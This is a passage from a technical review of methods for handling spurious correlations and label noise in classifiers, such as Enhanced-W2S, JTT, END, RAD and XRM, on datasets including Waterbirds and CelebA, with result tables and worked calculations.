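| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Cross-entropy pushes hardest on the labels to which the student assigns the lowest probability, π. The generalised loss pushes hardest at π = q/(1 + q), about 0.41 here, and very little when π is near zero. Zhang and Sabuncu also offer a truncated version that ignores an example when π is below a cutoff. With two classes and their cutoff of 0.5, this would drop every example whose label differs from the student's current prediction.

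This caution slows learning. With q at 1, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached at most 38.3% accuracy on a 100-class image dataset after 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy had reached 39.9% after seven. Values of q between 0 and 1 are a compromise between caution and speed.

Their guarantees also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends on nothing but the true class. A teacher that relies on the background breaks this assumption because it mislabels waterbirds on land far more often than waterbirds on water. For uniform noise with two classes, the guarantee also requires that fewer than half of the labels be wrong, which may not be true for the minority group.

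Nam and colleagues used the same loss for the opposite purpose, to make a model more biased. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) also found that the loss is better than cross-entropy for training biased models, because it emphasises easy examples. Liu, Dong and Lei reply that the loss has a different role in their method, where a teacher provides the labels and retraining uses only confident examples.

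The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from which contrary labels the loss ignores. Ignoring a label helps when the student recognises a waterbird in a forest and the teacher doesn't, but when the teacher is right and the student is following the background, it lets the student keep relying on that shortcut. Burns and colleagues had tried generalised cross-entropy on their own tasks without filtering by the student's confidence. They found no improvement over cross-entropy, though they didn't tune it carefully.

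### Results on four image datasets

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the method on Waterbirds and three other datasets. BFFHQ contains photographs of faces in which age and gender are correlated. ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object with typical backgrounds. They built BG-COCO themselves by correlating cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor ones. Minority examples make up 5% of the original training data in Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5% in BFFHQ, and 0% in ImageNet-9.

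The experiments used five pre-trained image models as teachers and students, giving up to ten pairs per dataset, and excluded pairs where the amount or mix of data changed which model was stronger. Each model's features stayed frozen during training, and only the classification layer was trained. In one setting, the teacher learned from the original, unbalanced data and then labelled data in which half the examples went against the correlation. In the other, the teacher learned from balanced data and labelled unbalanced data.

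Enhanced-W2S had higher average accuracy than ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. All three failures occurred with the biased teacher, and all involved the same image model, MAE. Across both settings, the mean relative gain in worst-group accuracy was 21.14% on Waterbirds, 3.81% on BFFHQ and 7.73% on BG-COCO. ImageNet-9 has no well-defined worst group. The settings separately look like this:

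| Mean relative gain | Average accuracy, biased teacher | Worst group, biased teacher | Average accuracy, balanced teacher | Worst group, balanced teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.7% | 32.2% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| BFFHQ | 3.1% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| BG-COCO | 4.5% | 3.7% | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.2% | – | 12.2% | – |

These gains are percentages of the original accuracy, so a rise from 25% to 33% counts as a gain of 32%. The large gain for Waterbirds comes mostly from the biased-teacher setting, and a few pairs with very low starting accuracy could account for much of it.

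Liu, Dong and Lei also removed each part of the method in turn. The next table gives the resulting loss of worst-group accuracy in percentage points:

| Change to the method | Teacher | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BG-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy instead of the generalised loss | Biased | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| No selection by confidence | Biased | 8.6 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Cross-entropy instead of the generalised loss | Balanced | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
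| No selection by confidence | Balanced | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

When the teacher is biased, selecting confident examples matters more on all three datasets than the choice of loss, but neither is consistently more important when the teacher is balanced.

On Waterbirds, they compared Enhanced-W2S with the auxiliary confidence loss and found larger gains in every case. Subtracting the published differences from the gains above gives the results for the auxiliary loss alone:

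| Mean relative gain on Waterbirds | Enhanced-W2S | Auxiliary confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, biased teacher | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| Worst group, biased teacher | 32.2% | 28.7% |
| Average accuracy, balanced teacher | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Worst group, balanced teacher | 10.1% | 6.2% |

The auxiliary loss therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the worst-group gain when the teacher was biased. On Waterbirds, it didn't, on average, make the student rely more on the shortcut than ordinary weak-to-strong training did. Because it trains on every example, most of the worst-group gain seems possible without discarding any.

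### How the settings were chosen

Liu, Dong and Lei chose p from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and q from 0, 0.2 and 0.7. They left out p = 1 with q = 0, which would repeat ordinary training, leaving 14 combinations. With a biased teacher, they capped p at 0.6 to make the filter favour the majority, which left nine. Applying that cap requires knowing beforehand that the teacher is biased and the unlabelled data isn't. They tried only four values of α for the auxiliary loss, so they didn't tune the two methods equally.

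The paper doesn't state which examples were used to score the combinations of settings. The only validation data it describes is a fifth of the test pool, set aside "when required". This pool has true labels and equal numbers from each group. If the settings were tuned on it, even average accuracy would have favoured those that work for the minority, because the minority makes up half of the images. Building such a validation set requires group annotations, even though the training steps don't.

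On Waterbirds, this split would have about 360 images, or 90 per group. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for one group is about 4 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences in the tables. Averaging over random seeds and model pairs reduces the noise, but choosing the best of 14 combinations on a small sample still tends to favour combinations that scored well on it by chance.

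The search also makes the removal tests weaker evidence when the teacher is balanced, because its 14 combinations include the settings without selection and those with cross-entropy. The full method therefore could not score below either reduced version on the tuning data. The biased-teacher result for selection is stronger evidence, because the cap on p excluded training on all the data and the full method still did better.

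### Low confidence marks the minority

For the biased-teacher setting, Liu, Dong and Lei plotted the student's entropy separately for the majority and the minority, using two model pairs on each of three datasets. The examples with the lowest entropy, where the student was most confident, came almost entirely from the majority. On these examples, both the weak labels and the student's own answers were nearly always correct. Selecting examples by high confidence therefore selected reliable weak labels, largely because it selected majority examples.

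Low confidence therefore marked the minority. Suppose the filter keeps 40% of the data (p = 0.4), all of it from the majority. The other 60% then contains the whole minority, so low confidence identifies minority examples with 83% precision and 100% recall. Enrichment is only 1.7, however, because half of this dataset already belongs to the minority. With a minority share of 5%, the same cut would have a precision of at most 8.3%. Flagging fewer examples could improve precision, but the plots don't cover data with a rare minority.

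A simple model shows why minority examples tend to have high entropy. Suppose the bird provides evidence of strength a and the background provides evidence of strength b, so that the student's score for the true class is a + b when they agree and a − b when they conflict. If a is 1 and b is 1.5, the scores are 2.5 and −0.5, which give the true class probabilities of 0.92 and 0.38, with entropies of 0.27 and 0.66. The student is unsure about the minority image because the two cues partly cancel.

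If the student ignores the bird (a = 0, b = 2.5), the scores are 2.5 and −2.5, and the entropy is 0.27 for both images. The student is now wrong about the minority image but as confident about it as about the majority image. Entropy can therefore reveal minority examples only when the student gives some weight to each cue. It cannot flag examples on which the student relies entirely on the shortcut, and a filter that keeps confident predictions would retain them.

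### Why discarding the minority can help it

Enhanced-W2S finds many minority examples in the biased-teacher setting and then discards them. This may raise worst-group accuracy, because half of the unlabelled images in this setting belong to the minority and the teacher may have mislabelled most of them. Training on those wrong labels can lead the student to rely more on the background than on the bird.

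In the earlier worked example, the average weak label was 0.9 on the majority and −0.2 on the minority, and the student that matched both averages followed the background. If the minority images are removed from the training data, any split of the student's score between bird and background fits the data as long as the two parts add up to 0.9. Training with squared error from zero weights divides the score in proportion to the squared strength of each feature. If the bird feature is 1.2 times as strong as the background feature, the bird part is 0.53 and the background part is 0.37, and the student now gets minority images right without having seen any.

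The result depends on the pre-trained features. If the background feature is stronger, the student still fails. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without minority images, and it did badly on the worst group even with correct labels, so removing minority images is not a general remedy.

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the effect of the minority share more directly and found that more minority images labelled by a biased teacher usually made the student worse on the minority. They kept the teacher fixed and raised the minority share of the unlabelled data from its original level to a half. The student's worst-group gain over its teacher fell for 8 of 10 model pairs on Waterbirds and for 7 of 10 on each of BFFHQ and BG-COCO.

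Their theory gives a related reason, on the assumption that the teacher's errors come from noise in a limited training set. Such a teacher is most accurate on data with the same mix of groups as that set. If the student can't represent the teacher's group features, it averages the teacher's errors over the unlabelled data. These errors are smallest when the unlabelled data has the same mix as the teacher's training set, and the benefit then extends to both groups. But with unlimited labelled data, this teacher would learn the true rule. The calculation above better fits a teacher that keeps following the background however much data it has.

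### When the teacher is balanced

In the other setting, the teacher learned from balanced data, so its labels on minority examples should be more reliable. When Liu, Dong and Lei raised the minority share of the unlabelled data from zero, the student's worst-group gain over its teacher increased for all ten pairs on Waterbirds and BG-COCO and for nine of ten on BFFHQ. Enhanced-W2S still raised worst-group accuracy by 10.1% on Waterbirds in this setting, although a filter that removed minority examples should do harm given these results.

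The filter may do little harm because there are few minority examples for it to remove. The minority makes up only 5% of the unlabelled Waterbirds images, and removing all of it would raise the squared gap from 0.2025 to 0.25. On BFFHQ, where the minority share is 0.5%, the gap would hardly change. The small minority share would not explain the gain, which must have another cause.

Results on ImageNet-9 show that group balance does not fully explain why the confident examples are useful. With a balanced teacher, every unlabelled image there has a background typical of its class, so filtering cannot change the minority share. Average accuracy still rose by 12.2%, and training on all the data instead of only the confident part lowered it by 4.5 percentage points.

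Liu, Dong and Lei suggest that confident examples show all the relevant features clearly, which keeps the student from relying on just one, and that the generalised loss limits the damage from wrong labels. These examples may also simply have more accurate labels. The entropy plots cover only the biased-teacher setting, so they can't show whether low confidence identifies minority-group examples when the teacher is balanced.

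### Other ways to act on confidence

Low confidence could also be a reason to keep an example. EleutherAI tested this with a loss that skips every example on which the student is confident, the reverse of Enhanced-W2S, but it was not convincingly better than cross-entropy. EleutherAI also fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's features and dropped the 10% of examples on which these disagreed most with the weak labels. Both this and training on the classifiers' answers instead of the weak labels did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. Relabelling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy didn't consistently improve results either. These were language tasks, and EleutherAI didn't report results for minority groups, so the tests are stronger evidence against simple filtering in general than against using it for spurious correlations.

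*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the strong student's confidence to decide which weak labels to replace. The student first learns to predict whether it can answer a given question correctly. It trains on its own answer if it predicts that it can, and otherwise on the weak label, which is first smoothed using a graph to bring the labels of related questions closer together. On Waterbirds, this rule would correct the label of a waterbird on a forest background if the student recognised the bird. It would also overwrite a correct weak label if the student wrongly believed that it knew the answer, so the student's predictions about its own correctness would have to be accurate on images with misleading backgrounds.

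The teacher can supply the signal instead. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal representations to predict whether each weak label is correct. Students trained on the labels that passed this filter often matched, and sometimes outperformed, students trained on true labels. The filter also favoured easier examples. If it did the same on Waterbirds, it would tend to keep birds on their usual backgrounds and discard many of the minority images, much as Enhanced-W2S does with a biased teacher.

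## How can minority examples be told apart from mislabelled or hard ones?

A model can get an example wrong, or be unsure about it, for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. The label may be a random slip, or the picture may be too poor to support either class. Errors, disagreement and low confidence can flag all of these examples, although they call for different treatment:

| Kind of example | Waterbirds version | Why a model struggles | Suitable treatment |
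|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | Waterbird in a forest, labelled "waterbird" | The background contradicts the label | Extra weight |
| Mislabelled | Waterbird on a lake, labelled "landbird" | Bird and background both contradict the label | Correct or drop |
| Ambiguous | Bird only a few pixels wide | The bird itself gives little evidence | Usually none |

A first model that has learned only the background will predict something other than the given label for both the minority image and the mislabelled one. On an ambiguous image, small differences between two models can change the answer, and the predicted probabilities are often close to even. Ambiguous images therefore tend to appear in disagreement sets and among high-entropy predictions, as well as among errors.

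Random label errors affect disagreement and entropy mainly through memorisation. If only one of two models has memorised its training labels, the two will disagree on mislabelled training images too. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network tends to fit the correct labels first, and that its entropy on mislabelled examples rises as it starts to fit the wrong labels as well.

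A method that gives flagged examples extra weight needs to tell minority, mislabelled and hard examples apart, but Enhanced-W2S doesn't, because it discards every example the student is unsure about.

### How random noise swamps an error set

Suppose 1% of 10,000 images belong to the minority, and a first model predicts from the background alone and is right about every majority image. With correct labels, its error set is exactly the 100 minority images. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the error set contains 990 mislabelled majority images and only 90 minority images, because the flipped labels of the other ten now match their backgrounds. Recall falls only to 90%, but precision falls from 100% to 8.3%.

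For a noise rate p and a minority share m, the same model gives

precision = m(1 − p) ÷ [m(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

This equals one-half when p = m. For example, if the minority makes up 1% of the data, mislabelling 1% of the images is enough to make half of the error set false alarms.

Extra weight then does harm. The majority has 8,910 correct labels, which keep a weight of 1, and 990 wrong ones, which receive the weight λ. Once λ is above 9, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones, and training favours the opposite of the true rule. With 20% noise, the threshold falls to 4. Just Train Twice (JTT) originally used far higher weights on Waterbirds and CelebA.

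Knowing each image's background isn't enough to tell minority examples from mislabelled ones. If 10% of the labels in the Waterbirds training set were flipped at random, about 350 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", while about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land would keep that label. About seven-eighths of the images labelled "waterbird" with land backgrounds would then be landbirds.

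### Uncertainty instead of errors

Oh and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the class labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. They compared standard training, JTT and Learning from Failure (the method of Nam and colleagues, which weights examples by a biased model's loss) with their own method, entropy-based debiasing (END):

| Worst-group accuracy | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
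| Waterbirds, standard training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, standard training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
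| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

With 20% noise on Waterbirds, JTT's average accuracy was 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The final model had learned roughly the opposite of the task, as the calculation above predicts. This reversal did not occur at 10% noise, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

END works as follows:

1. Train an identification model with mean absolute error, which largely ignores labels that the model finds very unlikely, plus a term that discourages overconfident predictions.
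2. Add random noise to the parameter updates, save several snapshots of the model and average their predictions.
3. Flag the examples whose averaged predictions have unusually high entropy.
4. Repeat the flagged examples in the training data and train a second model on the result in the standard way.

Entropy is used because it selects examples from the pictures alone. If labels flip at random, a list chosen this way contains wrong labels at about the same rate as the whole dataset. In the example above, 10% of the flagged labels would be wrong, compared with 92% in the error set. Oh and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model. The share of wrong labels is no greater among the model's highest-entropy examples than in the whole dataset, but it is greater among its highest-loss examples.

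The theorem is less informative about ambiguous examples. It shows that high-entropy examples have a low "spurious-cue score", meaning that their features, taken together, are unusual for their class. But the score adds up every feature that is more common in one class than the other, including features of the bird itself. A waterbird that looks like a landbird can therefore also score low, even if it is on a lake.

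The measured precision is also modest. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, minority examples made up at most 30% of the flagged images, which is six times their 5% share of the training data.

Oh and colleagues also tested END on data with natural measurement noise, where the task is to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. On one dataset, the mean squared error on the worst group was 0.86 with standard training, 1.20 when the second model trained with extra copies of high-loss examples, and 0.79 with END. END's gain over standard training is small relative to the variation between runs.

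They suggest a way to handle ambiguity as future work, by splitting the model's uncertainty into a part that comes from the data and a part that comes from not knowing the right parameters. With several snapshots, the usual split is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the snapshots + disagreement among the snapshots

If two snapshots both give "waterbird" a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 0.69 and none of it comes from disagreement. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the total is still 0.69, but 0.49 of it comes from disagreement. A blurred bird should look more like the first case. A clear waterbird in a forest could look like the second if the snapshots rely on the background to different degrees. Disagreement might therefore separate minority examples from ambiguous ones better than total entropy does, but this remains to be tested.

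### RAD and correction by neighbours

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, also use a first model's errors to find minority examples, but try to make that model rely more on the shortcut. Their method, regularised annotation of domains (RAD), fits a linear classifier to a trained network's features with a strong ℓ1 penalty, which pushes most of the weights to zero. They expect the few features that remain to encode the shortcut, so that the classifier mostly misclassifies minority examples. The full method, RAD-UW, then refits the final layer on all the data, with extra weight on the misclassified examples. Replacing the ℓ1 penalty in the first step with an ℓ2 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA, but only from 92.5% to 92.2% on Waterbirds.

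In these experiments, the group annotations were noisy but the class labels stayed correct. On CelebA, cutting all groups to equal size gave a worst-group accuracy of about 86% with correct annotations and 79% when 20% of the gender annotations were wrong. RAD-UW scored 83.5% at every noise level because it doesn't use these annotations in training. This result is a reason to avoid unreliable group annotations, but it doesn't show that RAD tolerates wrong class labels.

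In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) flipped class labels in the data used to refit the final layer. They tested RAD and the misclassification variant of selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), each with and without a correction step. This step replaces each example's label with the majority label among its k nearest neighbours in the network's feature space.

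| Worst-group accuracy | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds, RAD with correction | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds, SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Waterbirds, SELF with correction | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA, RAD with correction | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
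| CelebA, SELF | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| CelebA, SELF with correction | 83.5% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| CivilComments, RAD | 81.0% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 54.4% |
| CivilComments, RAD with correction | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments, SELF | 60.6% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| CivilComments, SELF with correction | 60.7% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 61.3% |

SELF collapses on Waterbirds at just 10% label noise because it finetunes only on the highest-loss examples, which are mostly mislabelled. Its disagreement variants select examples without using their labels, so they might do better, but the experiments didn't include them. The corrected version of SELF is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over ten runs on CelebA with 10% noise.

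Training the first model with a loss function that resists wrong labels doesn't make an error-based method robust to them. The less the model fits wrong labels, the more often its predictions differ from them, which puts the mislabelled examples in the error set. When Stromberg and colleagues trained RAD's first model with such a loss, worst-group accuracy on CelebA still fell from 80.7% at 10% label noise to 46.5% at 20%.

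Voting works well when neighbours share a true class and errors are independent. With 20% noise, a vote of 11 such neighbours gives the wrong label only about 1% of the time. With 30% noise, it is wrong 8% of the time, and reducing that to 1% takes about 31 neighbours. In the experiments, too, the best k increased with the noise.

The method may be less safe than the results suggest, for two reasons. First, the network had learned its features from correct labels, which helps keep the classes apart. Second, the tests without noise used k = 1, which probably left every label unchanged, so the "no noise" column can't show whether a vote damages labels that were correct to begin with.

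### When the neighbours erase the minority

The nearest neighbours of a waterbird in a forest may be landbirds in forests. If so, the vote changes a correct label to "landbird", and the image becomes an apparently ordinary majority example. Let s be the share of an image's neighbours that have the same true class as the image. With two classes and random noise at a rate p, a neighbour carries the image's correct label with probability

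s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p

If p is below one-half, this probability is above one-half only when s is also above one-half. When s is below one-half, adding more neighbours makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Even with s at 0.7 and no noise, a vote of 11 neighbours would overturn about 8% of the correct labels.

Weak labels add a further problem, because the teacher's wrong labels for a minority group tend to be the same. The next table shows the share of waterbirds on land with correct labels after a vote of 11, under three assumptions about their neighbours. The neighbours are treated as random draws from the original Waterbirds training images. The biased teacher, from the earlier worked example, is right on 95% of the majority and 40% of the minority.

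| Neighbours of a waterbird on land | 20% random noise | Biased teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | 80% | 40% |
| Waterbirds on any background | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Only other waterbirds on land | 99% | 25% |
| Birds of either class on land | About 1% | Nearly 0% |

Under random noise, most labels in every group are still correct, so a vote within a group can fix the wrong ones. When a teacher mislabels most of a group, the same vote makes the correct labels wrong. Voting then helps only if the features place waterbirds on land among waterbirds on water, which is close to the neighbourhood condition discussed earlier for weak-to-strong training.

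The experiments provide little evidence about erasure. In the Waterbirds data that Stromberg and colleagues used for refitting, half of each class is on each background, so the minority isn't rare. CelebA is a better test, because blond men make up only about 0.9% of the refitting data. RAD with correction still reached 83.2% there at 10% noise, which suggests that voting left enough blond men with usable labels. But the published label accuracies cover the whole dataset, so they would barely change even if every blond man had the wrong label.

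On a set of coloured digits, where the class is whether a digit is below five, label accuracy fell when the correction used too many neighbours or too many rounds of voting. Stromberg and colleagues think this happened because some small clusters of images lie closer to the opposite class than to their own, so wrong labels spread into them. With only 3 to 7 neighbours, the correction raised RAD's worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 89.5% to 92.0% at 20% noise.

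END's advantage also depends on label errors being random. A weak teacher labels each picture based on what it shows, so a list chosen from the pictures can have a much higher share of wrong labels than the whole dataset. With the biased teacher above, 60% of the weak labels would be wrong even if the list contained exactly the minority examples.

### Overlap detection

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, by Shin, Cooper and Sala, offers a detector for the overlap examples described earlier, which combine an easy pattern with a hard one. It has two steps:

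1. Set aside the examples on which the teacher has low confidence. These count as "hard-only", with no easy pattern for the teacher to use.
2. Score each remaining example by the largest value of |x · h|, where x is its feature vector and h is the feature vector of any hard-only example. High scores count as overlap and low scores as "easy-only".

A test for abrupt changes in the sorted scores sets both cut-offs. The second step assumes that overlap examples share the hard pattern with hard-only ones. For a simplified model, the paper proves that the average product x · h is higher for overlap examples than for easy-only ones, by the squared length of the hard pattern's average feature vector.

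On Waterbirds, the easy pattern is the background and the hard one is the bird. Code an image as, with +1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for a missing pattern. A waterbird against plain grey is then (0, 1) and would be hard-only. The scores of three other images against it are:

- waterbird on a lake, (1, 1): score 1
- waterbird in a forest, (−1, 1): score 1
- lake with an unrecognisable bird, (1, 0): score 0

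The detector could therefore separate clear birds from blurred ones, which would help with ambiguity. But it puts the forest waterbird in the same set as the lake waterbird, because an overlap example is any example that contains both patterns, even if they conflict, as they do in minority examples. A teacher that relies on backgrounds is confident about both birds but wrong about the one in the forest. This breaks the method's assumption that the teacher is mostly right on overlap examples.

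Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with a half-billion-parameter teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student's accuracy generally rose as they increased the share of detected overlap examples in its training data from 0% to 100%. With too few overlap examples or too unreliable a detector, the student could do worse than its teacher. In an experiment on artificial data, most of the improvement came on hard-only examples, where the teacher's labels were guesses. A minority example is harder, because the student has to override a wrong label that the teacher gave with high confidence.

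### Training dynamics, several teachers and true labels

The order in which a model learns examples isn't enough to separate minority, mislabelled and hard ones. Nam and colleagues found that the loss on minority images falls late in training, and networks also tend to fit wrong labels late. Held-out predictions might be more informative. A model can learn to recognise a waterbird in a forest from images of other waterbirds, but it can't learn from other images that a particular picture will have the wrong label. Label spreading already uses a version of this difference, but it fails when the model learns the shortcut from the other images instead.

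Comparing the answers of several teachers can expose random errors. If five teachers are each wrong on 20% of images, and their errors are independent, their majority answer is wrong on about 6%. But if all five rely on the background, they will agree that the waterbird in the forest is a landbird. Agreement is therefore useful evidence only when the teachers are likely to make different mistakes. Shin and colleagues ran experiments in which the teacher was Snorkel, a system that combines several weak sources of labels, but they studied overlap rather than whether agreement among the sources identifies wrong labels.

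A small number of true labels can show whether it is safe to give the error set extra weight. In the example with 10% random noise, checking 50 randomly chosen images from the error set would reveal about 46 wrong labels. Random errors and errors from a shortcut can both leave most of the flagged labels wrong, so to tell which kind they are, someone would also have to check whether the mislabelled images share a feature, such as a forest background. Ambiguous images may need a second annotator, since one person's label doesn't show whether the bird was unclear.

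## How much group information do these methods still need?

Researchers often say that a method needs no group annotations when it only does without them in training. Annotations can also play a part in choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the number of epochs) and in evaluating the finished model. Every worst-group accuracy requires an annotated test set, and most of the methods discussed so far also use annotations to choose their settings:

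| Method | Group annotations for training | Group annotations for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Every training example | Validation set |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | Held-out set | Validation set |
| Just Train Twice (JTT), Learning from Failure, CVaR DRO | None | Validation set |
| Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) | None | Half of the validation set |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining with fixed settings | None | None |

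Enhanced-W2S also trains without group annotations, but its settings may come from a validation set with equal numbers from each group.

### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of settings matters. They tuned three methods for average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy. One was CVaR DRO, the method described earlier that trains on the highest-loss examples. If these make up a fraction α of the training data, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

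max over q of Σᵢ qᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ), with Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn)

where n is the number of training examples and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The maximum puts the largest allowed weight on the hardest examples. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, this quantity is at least as high as the average loss of any group, so lowering it also limits the worst group's loss.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
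|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. All three methods tuned this way did worse than standard training tuned for the worst group (72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA).

The two targets conflict because the settings that help the worst group lower average accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training. Both let a model fit its training data more closely, which shrinks JTT's error set and weakens the effect of giving examples extra weight.

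The group sizes don't reliably give the right settings either. The best α for CVaR DRO on CelebA was 0.0085, close to the 0.9% share of blond men. On Waterbirds it was 0.2, although waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images.

### How small can the annotated set be?

The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. When Liu and colleagues cut it to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of its size, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 84.0%, 86.9% and 76.0%, respectively. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed at 81.1% for the first two cuts and was 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set, or 993 images.

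A random twentieth would contain about seven waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and nine blond men in CelebA, so one extra mistake would lower the measured accuracy on these groups by 14 and 11 percentage points, respectively. Since the samples are about equally unreliable, the different results on the two datasets may be partly due to chance.

LaBonte and colleagues chose SELF's settings using only 1% of the available annotations, which is 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. They report that SELF still worked well and lost less accuracy than DFR when annotations were very scarce. But a random sample of 99 CelebA photographs contains only about one blond man, so the measured accuracy for that group would usually be either 0% or 100%, which is hardly enough to rank settings. The result therefore suggests that most of the settings they tried work reasonably well, and that SELF may depend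 less on tuning than JTT does. Choosing SELF's settings by average accuracy would test this more directly.

Annotating six images takes little time, but the annotator still has to know what the shortcut is. Evaluation also needs a larger set. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with seven images from a group, compared with 1.4 points with the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set.

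### A gain without any tuning

The 95/5 split described earlier, in which LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on held-out training data, needs no group annotations before the final evaluation because they kept all settings fixed. It clearly raised worst-group accuracy on only two of the four datasets:

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
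| Training on all the data | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| 95/5 split | 72.4% | 74.1% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

LaBonte and colleagues describe the gain as "up to 17%", although the difference on CivilComments here is 20.5 points. The 17% figure fits another of their tables, which gives the best result from four ways of splitting the data. If they chose the best split by its worst-group accuracy, they used group annotations to get that result.

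The held-out data seems essential. Retraining the last layer on data the network had already seen changed worst-group accuracy by less than two points on every dataset.

On MultiNLI, the split lowered accuracy by three points. LaBonte and colleagues suspect the first stage had too little data, because more data had raised the worst-group accuracy of standard training there. They recommend the split only if standard training does about as well without the held-out 5%. Checking this for the worst group would require group annotations.

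The split is cheap to try, but without annotations it is hard to know whether it has helped.

### Inferring groups for training and tuning

Another approach is to infer groups for the validation set as well as the training set. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, do this with two "twin" networks. Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), works as follows:

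1. Split the training data randomly in half and train one network on each half.
2. During training, compare each example's label with the prediction of the network that doesn't train on it. If they differ, replace the label with the prediction with probability (p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1), where p is the network's confidence in its prediction and K is the number of classes.
3. Repeat with different settings and keep the pair of networks that ends with the most changed labels.
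4. Mark every example whose original label at least one of the two networks gets wrong. Each combination of class and mark is then a group.

With two classes, the probability in step 2 is 2p − 1, so a wrong prediction with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time, and one with 55% confidence replaces it 10% of the time. If the confident mistakes come from the shortcut, the new labels follow it too, and the networks rely on it more and more. A network can't memorise the labels of examples it doesn't train on, so XRM doesn't need precise early stopping.

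Step 4 works on validation data too, because neither network has trained on it. The inferred groups can therefore replace human annotations both in training a model with group DRO and in choosing its settings. Pezeshki and colleagues compared them with human annotations and with using the classes alone as groups:

| Worst-group accuracy of group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
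|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 67.3% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 66.6% |
| Human annotations | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| XRM groups | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |

The average is 80.4% with XRM groups and 80.5% with human annotations. On a dataset of coloured digits, XRM groups gave 69.7% and the original annotations gave 10.1%, because XRM separated out the digits with unusual colours.

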